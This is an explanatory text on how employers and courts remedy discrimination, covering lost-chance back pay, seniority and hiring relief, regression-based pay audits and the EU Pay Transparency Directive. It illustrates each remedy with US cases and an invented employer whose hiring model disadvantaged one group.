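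The Seventh Circuit applied the idea eight years later. Chicago had promoted firefighters to lieutenant from racially separate lists after a 1986 exam, and white firefighters who had lost out sued. Juries had to estimate the chance that each of 19 plaintiffs would have risen above lieutenant. They found that most would certainly have become captains. They gave one man a 90% chance of becoming a captain and a 100% chance of becoming a battalion chief, which was inconsistent because only captains can become battalion chiefs.

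Easterbrook (2004), in *Biondo v. City of Chicago*, rejected these estimates but called the lost-chance method "the best way to handle probabilistic injuries". The city had not disputed the method, so the court did not have to answer objections to it.

The plaintiffs had testified about their dedication and long hours studying, but promotion depended on beating other firefighters who also studied hard. Easterbrook wanted evidence of what had happened to comparable people, such as the 25 who ranked just above the plaintiffs and did become lieutenants, but nobody had provided it. The court therefore used the average promotion rate. About 33% of lieutenants who sought promotion became captains, so each plaintiff who had not yet reached captain would get 33% of the extra benefits of that rank. Some could also get 14% of the benefits of becoming a battalion chief, because the court estimated that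 41% of captains went on to that rank, and 0.33 × 0.41 is about 0.14.

The number of victims also affects these percentages. If the 19 were the only victims, together they had lost at most three captaincies. If they were a random sample of a larger group, the court could apply 33% to each of the 13 who had not reached captain, which comes to about 4.3 captaincies. An employer that knows about all 410 rejected applicants can avoid this problem by making their chances add up to its total.

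### What *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* changed

Women who worked for Wal-Mart alleged companywide discrimination in pay and promotions. A federal appeals court thought a judge could examine a sample of their claims, then apply the share of valid claims and the average award to everyone else. The invented employer could sample 41 of the 410 people. If four had valid claims for $30,000 each, it would assume 40 valid claims in total and pay $1.2 million.

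The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011) called this "Trial by Formula" and rejected it. Title VII forbids back pay for someone the employer turned down for any reason other than discrimination. The majority held that a class action cannot take away the employer's right to prove such a reason for each person. All nine justices also agreed that the women suing Wal-Mart could not seek back pay through the kind of class action designed for injunctions, which does not require the court to notify members or let them opt out.

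Since then, plaintiffs in private class actions have found it much harder to get an equal-share award when the employer wants to contest individual claims. An employer can still give up its right to contest them in a settlement, and may want to if a fixed total costs less than hundreds of hearings.

The statute also creates a problem for lost-chance payments. The 410 rejected applicants had an average chance of less than 10%, so the employer could argue that it would probably have rejected each of them anyway. If courts accepted that argument, the employer would owe nothing for 40 missing jobs. If courts required specific evidence about each person and the employer had none, it could owe all 410 a full award, or $12.3 million in total. Lost-chance payments avoid both results, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether Title VII allows them.

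### *Gulino v. Board of Education*

New York City's teachers received individual decisions, in a process that has lasted for decades. The state required teachers to pass the Liberal Arts and Sciences Test (LAST) for a permanent license. K-12 Dive reports that, according to the original complaint, 93% of white test-takers passed, compared with 53% of Black and 50% of Latino test-takers. The impact ratios were therefore 0.57 and 0.54. Teachers who failed could keep teaching, but for lower pay and without some benefits.

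The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gulino v. New York City Board of Education* traces the case from November 1996. A judge ruled for the Board in 2003, but an appeals court reopened the dispute over the LAST in 2006. In 2012, Judge Kimba Wood found that the Board had violated Title VII because the test had not been properly validated. The courts did not accept the Board's compliance with state law as a defense. After *Wal-Mart*, Wood narrowed the original class, and in 2013 she certified a new class for damages, whose members had to receive notice and a chance to opt out. In 2014 she appointed a special master to hear the claims.

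In *Gulino v. Board of Education*, the Board wanted to reduce every award by 25%, because it had hired only 75% of applicants who passed the test and met the other requirements. It also wanted a class-wide discount for attrition. Wood (2015) refused both. She had already found enough vacancies for every qualified class member. A discount based on average attrition would underpay people who would have stayed and overpay those who would have left early. The Board could still raise either issue at an individual hearing.

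Posner's reasoning would have supported the first reduction, because a 75% chance of a job justifies 75% of the pay. Wood's finding about vacancies may answer this argument, but it does not explain why one in four qualified applicants did not get a full-time job. Some may have taken other jobs, and the hearings at least let the Board look for such reasons in each case.

The hearings did not start from nothing. Wood (2018), in *Gulino v. Board of Education*, adopted common rules for calculating awards:

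- A teacher would normally have received a permanent post 18 months after first failing the test. If the Board had demoted a regular teacher for failing, there was no such delay.
- Salaries followed the table agreed with the teachers' union.
- Back pay ran to the date of judgment if the evidence showed that the teacher would have stayed that long.
- The special master deducted other earnings month by month. The two sides could use an agreed figure instead of arguing over whether someone had looked hard enough for work.

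These rules saved time by using shared assumptions where individual evidence was weak or expensive to collect.

The Board appealed the first 347 judgments. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld them all in *Munoz v. Board of Education* (2021). It called individual awards the normal rule and class-wide ones the exception. Individual hearings were practical because, even on the Board's own figures, the vast majority of these teachers would have been hired. The court contrasted this with a Miami case in which 35 police officers were eligible for two promotions and a pro rata reduction was appropriate. The Board complained of windfalls, but the court replied that the Board's statistical projections were not necessarily more accurate than the individual decisions. The Board had argued earlier in the case that back pay was "highly individualized".

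The hypothetical employer is much closer to the Miami case. Its rejected applicants had about a 10% chance of a job, so it cannot rely on *Gulino* to show that hearings would identify the right people.

In *Gulino v. Board of Education* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York awarded one teacher $982,621, including $775,882 in back pay, $96,783 in interest and $91,166 for extra tax. Smaller sums covered leave, annuity contributions and $528 in test fees. The court also ordered pension relief and retroactive seniority, so her records would show a permanent post from January 2004 to April 2021.

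In March 2022, the Board agreed to stop appealing judgments worth about $660 million. Press reports in 2023 put the expected total at about $1.8 billion for some 5,200 people, or roughly $346,000 each. In August 2025, the court began entering final judgments for the remaining class members. It was still handling individual claims in October 2026, almost 30 years after the case began, and an appeal by one of the original plaintiffs was pending. One law firm received $248,525 in fees and costs for one month's work, an amount equal to a fifth of the total the invented employer owes group B.

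### Refunds to Dutch students

Repayment is much simpler when an organization knows whom it harmed and how much it took from them. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to help choose which students to investigate for grant fraud, in this case living with their parents while collecting the higher grant for students who live away from home. The score used age, type of education and distance from the parents' address, and it led DUO to check students with a migration background more often.

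The government apologized in March 2024. That November, it set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, an average of about €6,000 each. The refunds cover grants that DUO had reclaimed and fines it had imposed after using the score to select students. Each student gets back what they paid, so the amounts differ. Students don't have to prove that they were entitled to the grant.

Some of them probably were not, and for them the refund is a windfall. In return, the government avoids thousands of disputes about where people were living years ago. The hypothetical employer could use the same method to refund an application fee, but it has no record of the wages a rejected applicant would have earned.

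### Rescoring rejected applicants

The invented employer has the model's logs, so it can rescore all 410 people, which no court could do for the manual decisions in *Kyriazi*. It should first rerun the old model to check that it reproduces the original scores. It can then run the corrected model on all 1,500 applicants, as it would to estimate the shortfall, and base each person's payment on their chance of being hired. Including group A would supply some of the comparative evidence that Easterbrook found missing in Chicago.

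The rejected applicants' chances of being hired may not add up to the shortfall of 40 jobs. Suppose the corrected model predicts 130 jobs for group B, with 70 going to the 90 people the employer hired and 60 to people it rejected. Paying the rejected applicants for their full chances would cost $1.8 million. To stay within $1.2 million, the employer would have to reduce every payment by a third. Claimants could object that the total should have been based on the 60 jobs rejected applicants lost rather than the net shortfall of 40.

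Equally accurate models can also produce very different payments for the same person. If one model gives an applicant a 35% chance and another gives 5%, the payment could be $10,500 or $1,500. Averaging the two estimates would give 20%, or $6,000. Averaging across several good models is fairer than letting the employer choose one, and it makes individual payments depend less on random differences between models. It doesn't remove errors that all the models share.

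Rescoring is easier to defend than the sampling plan in *Wal-Mart* because it uses each person's own application. But a score is a prediction, and the employer would keep its right to prove that it had a lawful reason for rejecting someone. Claimants need a similar right to correct their records, such as when the software misread a license or left out a job. A short review of disputed facts would cost far less than 410 full hearings.

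For the invented employer, the best option is probably a settlement that pays claimants in proportion to the chance they lost and includes such a review. If the logs are too incomplete to separate strong candidates from weak ones, equal shares are better, because percentages would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Neither method compensates people who never applied because they expected to be rejected. *Teamsters* lets them try to prove a claim, but they have no application to rescore.

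## Giving back jobs and seniority

Back pay does not give a rejected applicant the job, the promotions it could have led to, or the years of service that protect people from layoffs. An employer can restore some of this, but jobs and rank are scarce, so other workers or applicants often have to give something up. The table starts with the remedies that affect them least.

| Remedy | What the rejected applicant gets | Who bears the cost |
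|---|---|---|
| Invitation to reapply | A new decision under the corrected process | Other applicants, who face slightly more competition |
| Front pay | The difference in pay until a job opens | The employer |
| Priority for the next vacancies | First claim on a job | Later applicants |
| Retroactive seniority | Rank dated from when they should have started | Colleagues hired since then |
| Displacement | The job itself, immediately | The person who now holds it |

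An employer has a financial reason to offer jobs early. Under *Ford Motor Co. v. EEOC* (1982), back pay normally stops growing once the employer offers the claimant the job without conditions, even if the offer doesn't include retroactive seniority. An invitation to reapply is not enough, because the employer could reject the person again.

### Three theories of seniority relief

Early disputes over seniority often involved workers whom employers had hired but kept in the worst jobs. Suppose a Black worker has spent 20 years in a paper mill's segregated department. The mill opens its better-paid department to everyone but counts only years worked in that department toward seniority, so this worker ranks below a white colleague who joined it last year.

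A 1967 note in the *Harvard Law Review* set out three responses. Under the "status quo" theory, the mill only has to stop discriminating, and the worker starts at the bottom of the new department. Under the "rightful place" theory, the worker can count all 20 years of service when competing for the next vacancy, but nobody loses a current job. Under the "freedom now" theory, the worker can immediately take a job from someone with less service.

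A federal appeals court chose the rightful-place approach in a 1969 case about a Louisiana paper mill, and other courts followed. Under the status quo theory, past segregation would have determined promotions for decades. The "freedom now" theory conflicted with what Title VII's supporters had promised. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Franks v. Bowman Transportation Co.* (1976) reprints a 1964 memorandum in which two senators assured colleagues that employers would not be required, or even permitted, to fire white workers to hire Black ones.

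### *Franks v. Bowman* and the burden on colleagues

Bowman, a trucking company, had refused to hire Black applicants as long-distance drivers. A trial judge gave them priority for driving jobs but no seniority for the years they had missed. Bowman paid drivers by the mile and let them choose work in order of seniority. Someone it rejected in 1971 and hired in 1976 would therefore have ranked behind everyone it had hired in between, which would have affected that person's pay and job security for the rest of their career.

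The Supreme Court ruled that victims should normally receive seniority dating from their original applications. It distinguished *benefit seniority*, which determines things like vacation and pensions that the employer pays for, from *competitive seniority*, which determines who gets the best assignments and who loses a job first. Moving one worker up in competitive seniority therefore moves others down.

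Bowman argued that competitive seniority would hurt innocent colleagues. The Court gave several reasons for letting them bear part of the cost:

- This conflict arises whenever seniority decides who gets something scarce. If it were enough to defeat a claim, victims could almost never regain their place.
- Seniority was never beyond the reach of public policy. Federal law already gave returning soldiers the seniority they would have earned at home.
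- The victims were not asking for anyone's job or for colleagues to lose the seniority they had earned. Most victims would still rank below more people than if Bowman had hired fairly.
- Few victims were likely to return. Of 166 rejected Black applicants who had claimed to be qualified, Bowman had hired only about five to seven under the judge's order.

A judge can still refuse to award seniority if it would do unusual harm to colleagues. Applicants get priority for a job only if they are qualified now. The employer can defeat an individual claim by proving that it had no vacancy at the time or that the person was unqualified.

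Chief Justice Burger called awarding competitive seniority "robbing Peter to pay Paul" and preferred front pay. Justice Powell added that reordering the seniority list costs the employer nothing and so does not deter discrimination. Bowman's lawyer had conceded that the company had no tangible interest in the question.

Powell was right about the burden on colleagues, but that is a better reason to shift it to the employer than to leave victims at the bottom of the seniority list. Front pay is also a poor substitute for protection from layoffs, because nobody knows what that protection is worth until layoffs come. The majority mentioned two ways to shift the burden, without deciding whether courts could order them. The employer could pay colleagues who lose out, or guarantee that none of them will lose a job because of the change. An employer correcting its own mistake can offer both.

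A year later, in *Teamsters*, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that courts can award this seniority even if the union contract doesn't provide for it. But it held that Title VII protects an ordinary seniority system, even one that prolongs the effects of discrimination from before the law took effect in 1965. That ended the broader version of the rightful-place theory, which had helped workers like the one in the paper mill.

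### Court-ordered hiring goals

Seniority relief under *Franks* goes to individual victims. A hiring goal instead sets the share of future hires that should come from a group, whose members do not have to prove that the employer harmed them.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld such a goal in *Sheet Metal Workers v. EEOC* (1986) for Local 28, a New York union founded in 1913 for white workers only, which admitted no Black members until 1969. The union paid for exam coaching for members' friends and relatives, and once disregarded test results because too many nonwhite applicants had passed. In 1974 its membership was 3.19% nonwhite. A judge ordered it to reach 29%, the nonwhite share of the local labor pool, by July 1981. The union missed the deadline, and the judge eventually extended it to August 1987. The judge also fined the union for disobeying other orders and put the money toward recruiting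 and training nonwhite workers.

Four justices concluded that courts may order goals when discrimination has been persistent or egregious, or when its effects would otherwise linger. Justice Powell cast the fifth vote to uphold this order. The four justices stressed that the goal was necessary, flexible and temporary. The judge had twice moved the deadline and had allowed smaller apprentice classes when work was scarce. No existing member lost a job, and most new members were still white. The four also said that in most cases a court need only stop the discrimination and compensate its victims.

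*United States v. Paradise* (1987) concerned Alabama's state troopers. In 1972 a judge found that the force had not employed a single Black trooper in its 37 years. By 1979, none of its 232 officers at the rank of corporal or above was Black. The judge later ordered the force to fill half of its openings for corporal with Black troopers, if qualified candidates were available, until Black troopers held 25% of those posts or the force had a fair promotion procedure. The force used the rule once, promoting eight Black and eight white troopers, before it proposed a new procedure.

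The Supreme Court upheld the order five to four. The factors in the main opinion were whether the relief was necessary, whether alternatives would work, how flexible the relief was, how long it would last, how the number it set related to the labor market, and how it affected other people.

Neither case produced a majority opinion on goals, and the Court has since become stricter about racial classifications. In its 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions, it still recognized a government interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Courts may therefore still be able to order goals for an organization like Local 28. A court would be unlikely to order one for an employer that suspends a faulty model after its first bad audit, because that employer's record is very different.

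### *United States v. Brennan*

New York City's school custodians supervise cleaning and maintenance in about 1,200 buildings. They earn more at larger schools, and seniority can decide who gets a transfer. Seniority also determines the order of layoffs. In 1993 more than 99% of permanent custodians were men and 92% were white, although about 20% of qualified workers were Black, 19% were Hispanic and 8% were women.

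The federal government sued in 1996 over three civil service exams and the city's reliance on word-of-mouth recruiting. Under a 1999 settlement, the city offered permanent jobs, earlier seniority dates or both to 63 Black, Hispanic, Asian or female employees, and 59 accepted. About half had never taken a disputed exam, and one was a white man whom the city had listed as Hispanic. Nobody had checked whether each person was a likely victim of discrimination.

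John Brennan and other white male colleagues sued, as did Ruben Miranda, a Hispanic custodian who had passed one of the exams that allegedly discriminated against Hispanic applicants. He said he had lost two transfers in 2005 to women whom the settlement had moved ahead of him. Meanwhile, the federal government stopped defending part of its own settlement.

The trial judge upheld much of the seniority as affirmative action under *Weber* and *Johnson*. The Second Circuit rejected that reasoning in *United States v. Brennan* (2011), holding that an affirmative action plan must be forward-looking and benefit every member of the group. Seniority for named individuals compensates them for past discrimination, so the employer needs evidence that they were victims. Miranda's case illustrates the difference, because a supposed plan for Hispanic workers had put a Hispanic worker at a disadvantage.

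The city therefore had to meet the *Ricci* standard by showing strong evidence that its exams or recruiting would have made it liable for disparate impact. The court held that the city also needed strong evidence that each recipient was a victim and received no more than make-whole relief.

"Strong" evidence here means more than a few scattered statements but less than the proof needed to win a discrimination suit. Whether evidence is strong depends on what the employer knew when it acted. The federal government wanted employers to be liable if a recipient later turned out not to be a victim. The court rejected that rule because few employers would then risk correcting anything voluntarily.

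The court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply this test. One judge agreed with that result but thought much of the guidance was unnecessary to the decision, which could weaken the guidance's authority. The decision binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

An employer acting on its own audit should decide, before offering anyone a job, whether it is compensating individuals or changing future opportunities for a whole group. The city's negotiator could not recall the government ever explaining why these employees should get seniority. The employer should also involve any union early. The court noted that colleagues could still arbitrate a breach of their union contract, even if the settlement satisfied Title VII.

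A corrected model can be evidence of a less discriminatory alternative and help identify the victims. The court observed that when an exam is invalid, it is almost impossible to know who would have been hired and when. An employer that can identify a specific better procedure can ask whom that procedure would have chosen. But the hypothetical employer's equally accurate models choose different people, which makes the victims harder to identify.

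### Forty places and 410 possible claimants

The invented employer has a shortfall of 40 hires and 410 rejected applicants from group B. It may not have to rank these applicants, because if they took up jobs at the rate reported in *Franks*, only 12 to 17 would accept. The employer should first find out which of them still want the job and are qualified now.

In the New York firefighter case, Garaufis considered separate groups for Black applicants the city had never hired and those it had hired late. Both groups sought retroactive seniority, but only the first sought priority for jobs. When the invented employer allocates places, it should also leave out anyone it has since hired, but consider giving them an earlier seniority date.

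If all 410 want a job, the employer could rank them in several ways:

| Rule | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Simple and hard to manipulate | Only about 4 of the 40 places would go to people who would have been hired |
| Earliest rejection first | Helps those who have waited longest | Ignores their chances of being hired |
| New work-sample test | Measures whether they can do the job now | Says less about whom the employer should have hired then |
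| Corrected model's score | About 14 of the 40 places would go to people who would have been hired | Depends on the choice of model |

The last figure uses the earlier estimate that each of the 60 strongest applicants had a 35% chance. The employer could average the scores from several good models, draw lots among applicants with nearly equal scores, and use the work sample only to confirm that applicants can do the job. The seniority of those hired could start when similar applicants from the same period began work. If that date is unclear, the median start date is a reasonable substitute, which the custodians' settlement used for some people.

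The employer also has to decide how fast to fill the 40 reserved jobs. At 390 hires a year, reserving every vacancy would fill them in about five weeks but shut out everyone else during that time. Reserving one vacancy in four would take about five months. Either way, newcomers, including some from group B, lose 40 jobs. If next year's applicants resemble last year's, newcomers' average chance of a job falls from 26% to about 23%.

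At the slower pace, claimants wait an average of about two and a half months. The job pays $45,000 and a typical claimant earns $31,250 elsewhere, so front pay for all 40 claimants would cost about $115,000. That seems a reasonable price for keeping most vacancies open to everyone.

Even with the best ranking, if only 14 of the 40 recipients would have been hired, the employer will struggle to show strong evidence that each one was a victim, as *United States v. Brennan* requires. Without a court order, it would be safer to offer places to the people rejected because of the model's fault, whatever their group. The first of the three candidate models, which ignores breaks in employment, would have selected 50 people whom the old model rejected, 25 from each group. The employer could offer all 50 priority because it had penalized those breaks without a good reason. Group B would get 25 places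 instead of 40, and the employer could still compensate other members of Group B in money.

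## Correcting pay gaps

An employer can raise one person's pay without taking a job or a place on the seniority list from anyone else. It also still employs many of the people it underpaid and has their records. Pay is therefore easier to correct voluntarily than hiring, and employers audit their own pay practices more often than any others. They can still get the correction wrong, and male professors sued three American universities that raised women's pay after an audit.

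### The regression audit

The standard tool is a *regression*, which estimates how much each factor adds to pay when the others stay the same. A simple version is

pay = *a* + *b* × years of experience + job + grade + place + *g* × woman + error.

"Job", "grade" and "place" are the amounts the regression adds for characteristics such as being an engineer, holding a senior grade or working in an expensive city. "Woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, so *g* is the unexplained gap. If *g* is −$3,000, women earn on average $3,000 a year less than men with the same job, grade, experience and place. The error is the part of each person's pay that the other terms don't explain. Many analysts use the logarithm of pay instead, which makes *g* an approximate percentage gap.

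The equation also gives each person a *predicted pay*. If the analyst sets "woman" to 0 for everyone, the prediction is what the employer would typically pay a man with the same record. Because it is an average, many men earn less than their own prediction.

The size of *g* depends heavily on the controls. Suppose an employer pays everyone in its junior grade $50,000 and everyone in its senior grade $70,000. Half the men but only 35% of the women are senior, although their experience is the same. Men then average $60,000 and women $57,000. A regression that doesn't control for grade gives a gap of $3,000, and one that does gives zero. If managers promoted people fairly, zero is the right estimate. If they held women back, grade is a tainted control, and including it hides the whole effect.

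Leaving out a factor can create a gap that isn't there. The false part is roughly

pay per unit of the missing factor × difference between men's and women's averages.

If each point on a performance scale adds $4,000 to pay and men score 0.75 points higher on average than women, a regression that omits performance will show a gap of $3,000 even if the employer pays men and women identically for the same work. But if the scores come from biased managers, adding them to the regression hides discrimination, just as controlling for grade can.

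An employer can therefore calculate several pay gaps from one payroll, and software can produce hundreds of versions in minutes. The employer should choose its main controls before it sees any results, report the gap with and without a control for job grade, and audit promotions separately.

### Who gets the raises

Suppose the invented employer has an office with 60 men and 40 women. An audit with sound controls compares each person's pay with the prediction for a man:

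| Actual pay | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 below prediction | 6 | 8 |
| $5,000 below | 12 | 14 |
| As predicted | 24 | 13 |
| $5,000 above | 12 | 4 |
| $10,000 above | 6 | 1 |

The men's differences average zero and the women's average −$3,000, a gap of 2.8 standard errors. Closing the gap costs 40 × $3,000 = $120,000 a year, and there are several ways to spend the money.

| Method | Yearly cost | Share of gap closed | Who gets nothing |
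|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for every woman | $120,000 | 100% | All men |
| Raise every woman below prediction up to it | $150,000 | 125% | 18 women and all men |
| Raise the same women by 80% of the distance | $120,000 | 100% | 18 women and all men |
| Raise anyone $10,000 below, of either sex, up to prediction | $140,000 | 33% | Everyone else, including 14 women and 12 men who are $5,000 below |

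Giving every woman the same raise makes sense when the cause of the gap affected all of them, such as a lower starting salary. Even a woman whose pay matches the prediction may be an excellent employee who would earn $3,000 more without the discrimination. But after the raise, the eight lowest-paid women would still earn $7,000 less than predicted.

Raising only the women who earn less than predicted is better if a few managers underpaid particular people. But raising their pay all the way to the prediction overcorrects, because it brings women below the men's average up to it and leaves the pay of women above it unchanged. Women would end up $750 ahead on average, while 18 men would still earn less than predicted.

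The last method treats men and women alike, so it carries the least legal risk. It closes only a third of the gap because six of the 14 raises go to men. It makes the most sense when the employer's real problem is erratic pay-setting.

A gap of zero doesn't show that the right people got raises. The employer could also close the gap by giving $12,000 each to ten women and nothing to the other 30. The yearly cost of $120,000 is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about $900 to $5,100, which would put the cost between $37,000 and $203,000.

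US law doesn't let an employer close the gap by cutting every man's pay by $3,000, a form of levelling down that would cost the employer nothing. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for men and women who do equal work in the same establishment, unless the difference comes from seniority, merit, output or another factor other than sex. An employer that is breaking this rule may not lower anyone's wage to comply, so it has to pay for the correction. The Act doesn't promise men future raises, but an employer that withheld raises from men because of their sex would risk a claim under Title VII.

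A raise also corrects only future pay. Under the Equal Pay Act, an underpaid woman can usually claim two years of back pay, or three if the violation was willful, and often the same amount again in damages.

### Virginia Commonwealth University and missing performance data

In the suits by male professors, the courts borrowed the affirmative action test from *Weber* and *Johnson*. The employer's plan must respond to a "manifest imbalance", must not unnecessarily harm other employees' interests, and must stop once it achieves balance.

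*Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University* (1996), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, concerned the first requirement. Male faculty at the university earned $10,827 more than female faculty on average. A committee ran a regression on 770 professors' salaries that included sex and seven controls: the national average salary for the person's field and rank, a doctorate, tenure, quick tenure, years at the university, other academic experience and time as a department chair. With these controls, the gap fell to $1,354 in 1989 and $1,982 when the committee repeated the analysis in 1991.

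The university multiplied the average gap by the number of women and added benefits, which produced a fund of more than $440,000. It then divided the fund case by case. Of 201 eligible women, 172 applied, and every applicant got a raise. The raises ranged from 1% to 40% of salary, with a median of $1,414.

Five male professors objected that the regression left out teaching, publications and service, although the university had always based raises on them. It also did not account for the higher salaries that former administrators kept when they went back to teaching, and 71 of the 82 former administrators were men. The university replied that nobody could measure performance consistently across disciplines, that rank and tenure partly reflected it, and that there was no reason to think women were less productive.

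The appeals court voted nine to five to overturn a ruling for the university and send the case back for trial on whether the study was valid. Judge Luttig, who would have ruled for the men outright, argued that a study cannot assume equal performance when its purpose is to test whether performance explains the gap. Judge Michael pointed out in dissent that the men's expert had never run a regression to show that the missing factors mattered.

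Luttig's logic is sound, but the dissent was right to ask for numbers. If the 201 eligible women were all the women in the study, former administrators made up about 12% of the men and 5% of the women. Former administrators would have needed to keep an extra $28,000 each to explain the whole 1991 gap, by the formula for a missing factor. An advantage that large seems unlikely, because the median raise implies a salary of about $43,000. Omitting past administrative service from the analysis probably inflated the gap but did not create all of it.

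When the estimated pay gap sets the budget for the correction, even a partial overstatement matters. Judge Wilkins noted that if the study overstated the gap, the fund was larger than the remedy required. With 201 women, overstating the gap by $500 each adds about $100,000 a year to the fund. The Virginian-Pilot's *VCU Salary Lawsuit Makes an Issue of Inequity Settlements* reported that the trial, due to begin in September 1996, would depend on whether the study was statistically valid.

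### Three estimates at the University of Minnesota

*Maitland v. University of Minnesota* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, 1998) describes three regressions of pay at the university, which was settling salary claims by female academic staff in 1989. The women's statistician left out rank and market pay, believing that discrimination had shaped both, and found a gap of between 4.1% and 10.3%. The university's statistician included them and found a gap of 2%, which was not statistically significant. The two sides compromised on a model with some of the disputed controls, which put the gap at 6%.

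The settlement provided $3 million for raises in three phases. The first gave every woman a 3% raise. A uniform percentage is simple, but it gives $3,000 to someone earning $100,000 and $1,500 to someone earning $50,000, regardless of whom the employer underpaid more. Staff of either sex could also apply for a raise to correct a "manifest inequity". Ian Maitland, a male professor, sued without applying, arguing that there had been no gap to correct.

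A trial judge accepted the women's study and ruled for the university. The appeals court reversed because the choice between the studies had to be made at trial. It thought a gap of 6% or 10% might well justify the raises, but an insignificant gap of 2% probably would not. A judge's approval of the settlement made little difference because that judge had openly left the question undecided. The court also refused to shield the university's officials from personal liability at that stage, partly because they had agreed to the raises knowing that their own study showed no significant gap.

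Maitland later settled. The Center for Individual Rights, whose lawyers helped represent him, reports in *Prof. Maitland settles his case against U. Minnesota* that he gained the right to ask a court to stop future sex discrimination in the university's pay.

The payroll data alone could not have settled the dispute over rank. The two sides needed evidence on whether the university promoted equally qualified women and men at the same rate. A compromise between two estimates can be a sensible way to end a lawsuit, but it does little to help an employer prove to someone outside the settlement that the gap was real.

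### Raising people to the average at Northern Arizona University

Northern Arizona University used the method that overshoots in the worked example. Its 1993 study predicted what each of 493 faculty members would earn as a white man with the same rank, discipline and years of service. The president then raised the pay of women and minority men who earned less than predicted, at a cost of $207,613. White men received no such raises, although 192 of them also earned less than predicted.

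In *Rudebusch v. Hughes* (2002), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the men's main argument under Title VII, that the university should have considered them for raises too. The men had not shown that their low pay was related to race or sex, and the university had found the money specifically for this correction. The court suggested that it might rule differently if an employer took money meant for general raises and gave it only to women and minorities.

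But the court saw a problem with using an average as the target, because some people will always be below an average. It sent the case back for a decision on whether the raises had gone further than necessary to remove the gap. In 2004 a trial judge found that they had, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Rudebusch v. Arizona* (2006).

The raises for minority men also had to satisfy the Constitution, which binds public universities. Viewing the evidence in the plaintiffs' favor, the appeals court found a violation because the unexplained racial difference was as small as $87 and not statistically significant. The president was not held personally liable because the law had been unclear in 1993.

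The university had tried to repair the damage before the 2004 ruling. In 1994 a new president spent about $693,000 on further raises, including at least $1,240 for each white man in the affected departments. The men's lawyers argued that the men were still paid less than the 1993 study had predicted, even though they had attacked that study as flawed. In 2006 the judge awarded 40 white male professors $1.4 million, according to the Chronicle of Higher Education's *White, Male Professors in Arizona Win Judgment* (2006). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rudebusch v. State of Arizona* puts the total the defendants paid at $1,601,225, more than seven times the yearly cost of the original raises.

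An employer can reduce the risk by using the regression to choose whose pay to examine, then reviewing each person's work, history and closest colleagues before setting a raise. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit pointed to Arizona State University, which had let all faculty paid less than predicted make individual claims. In the worked example, that would mean reviewing 22 women and 18 men. The employer should then rerun the regression with the proposed raises to check that they don't reverse the gap. All three decisions came before *Ricci*, so an employer that limits raises to one sex today would also be wise to have a strong basis in evidence.

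### The EU's 5% trigger

European law, by contrast, specifies when large employers must act. The Pay Transparency Directive (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) sets minimum rules that each member state must write into national law. Employers with at least 100 workers will have to report their pay gaps, starting in June 2027 for those with 150 or more and June 2031 for the rest.

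An employer must carry out a *joint pay assessment* with workers' representatives if three conditions all hold, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Pay Transparency Directive* sets out:

1. Women's and men's average pay differs by at least 5% in some category of workers.
2. Objective, gender-neutral criteria do not justify the difference.
3. The employer has not remedied the unjustified difference within six months of reporting it.

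A category consists of people who do the same work or work of equal value, so it can include different jobs. That limits the use of job as a control. If a company pays its mostly female laboratory staff less than its mostly male technicians, a regression that controls for job will treat the difference as explained. But if the two jobs are of equal value, the company has to justify the difference under the directive.

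The first condition uses plain averages, and a regression becomes relevant only when the employer tries to justify the difference. Suppose the office of 60 men and 40 women were in Italy, all 100 did work of equal value, and the men averaged €60,000 and the women €57,000. The gap would be exactly 5%. If the employer reported it on June 7, 2027, it would have until early December to justify or remedy it.

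A raise of €100 for every woman would reduce the gap to 4.8%. This might keep the office below the trigger in its next report, but it should not count as a remedy because nearly all of the unjustified difference would remain. Individual women could still claim equal pay whatever the category's average.

In the joint assessment, the employer and the representatives compare pay in each category, look for reasons for any differences and agree on measures to correct the unjustified ones. They must also evaluate the measures from any earlier assessment. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, notes that the directive does not define the exact limits of the assessment.

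Member states had until June 7, 2026 to adopt the rules. Only Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *EU Pay Transparency* (National Law Review, 2026). Greece followed in July. Spain's government adopted a decree, published on November 18 as *Real Decreto-ley 39/2026, de 17 de noviembre* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026). *Estos son los nuevos derechos de transparencia en salarios y condiciones laborales* (Olías, 2026) reports that the standing committee of Congress then ratified it with the support of every party except Vox, which stayed away.

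Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026) gives this picture as of November 20:

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| In force | Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovakia, Spain |
| Adopted but not yet in force | Finland |
| Partly in force | Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Poland |
| Not in force | The other 15 |

The last group ranges from France, where a bill has reached the Senate, to Sweden, whose government has said that it does not intend to propose one. The national versions also differ in ways that affect a correction. Spain requires reports from employers with as few as 50 workers. In Lithuania, employers will send monthly payroll data to the social insurance authority, which will calculate the gaps, so employers cannot choose a method that makes their gaps look smaller. Slovakia gives workers a right to equal pay with colleagues of either sex, which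 favors raising the pay of anyone whose low pay has no good explanation.

### Keeping the gap closed

A one-time raise does not change the process that produced the gap. At Virginia Commonwealth, the unexplained gap grew by $628 in the two years between the first and second studies, before anyone received a raise, though some of that growth may be due to chance. In Arizona, the legislature funded general "market adjustments" in 1990, and department heads recommended who should get them. The president found that these adjustments had not reduced the gaps between groups.

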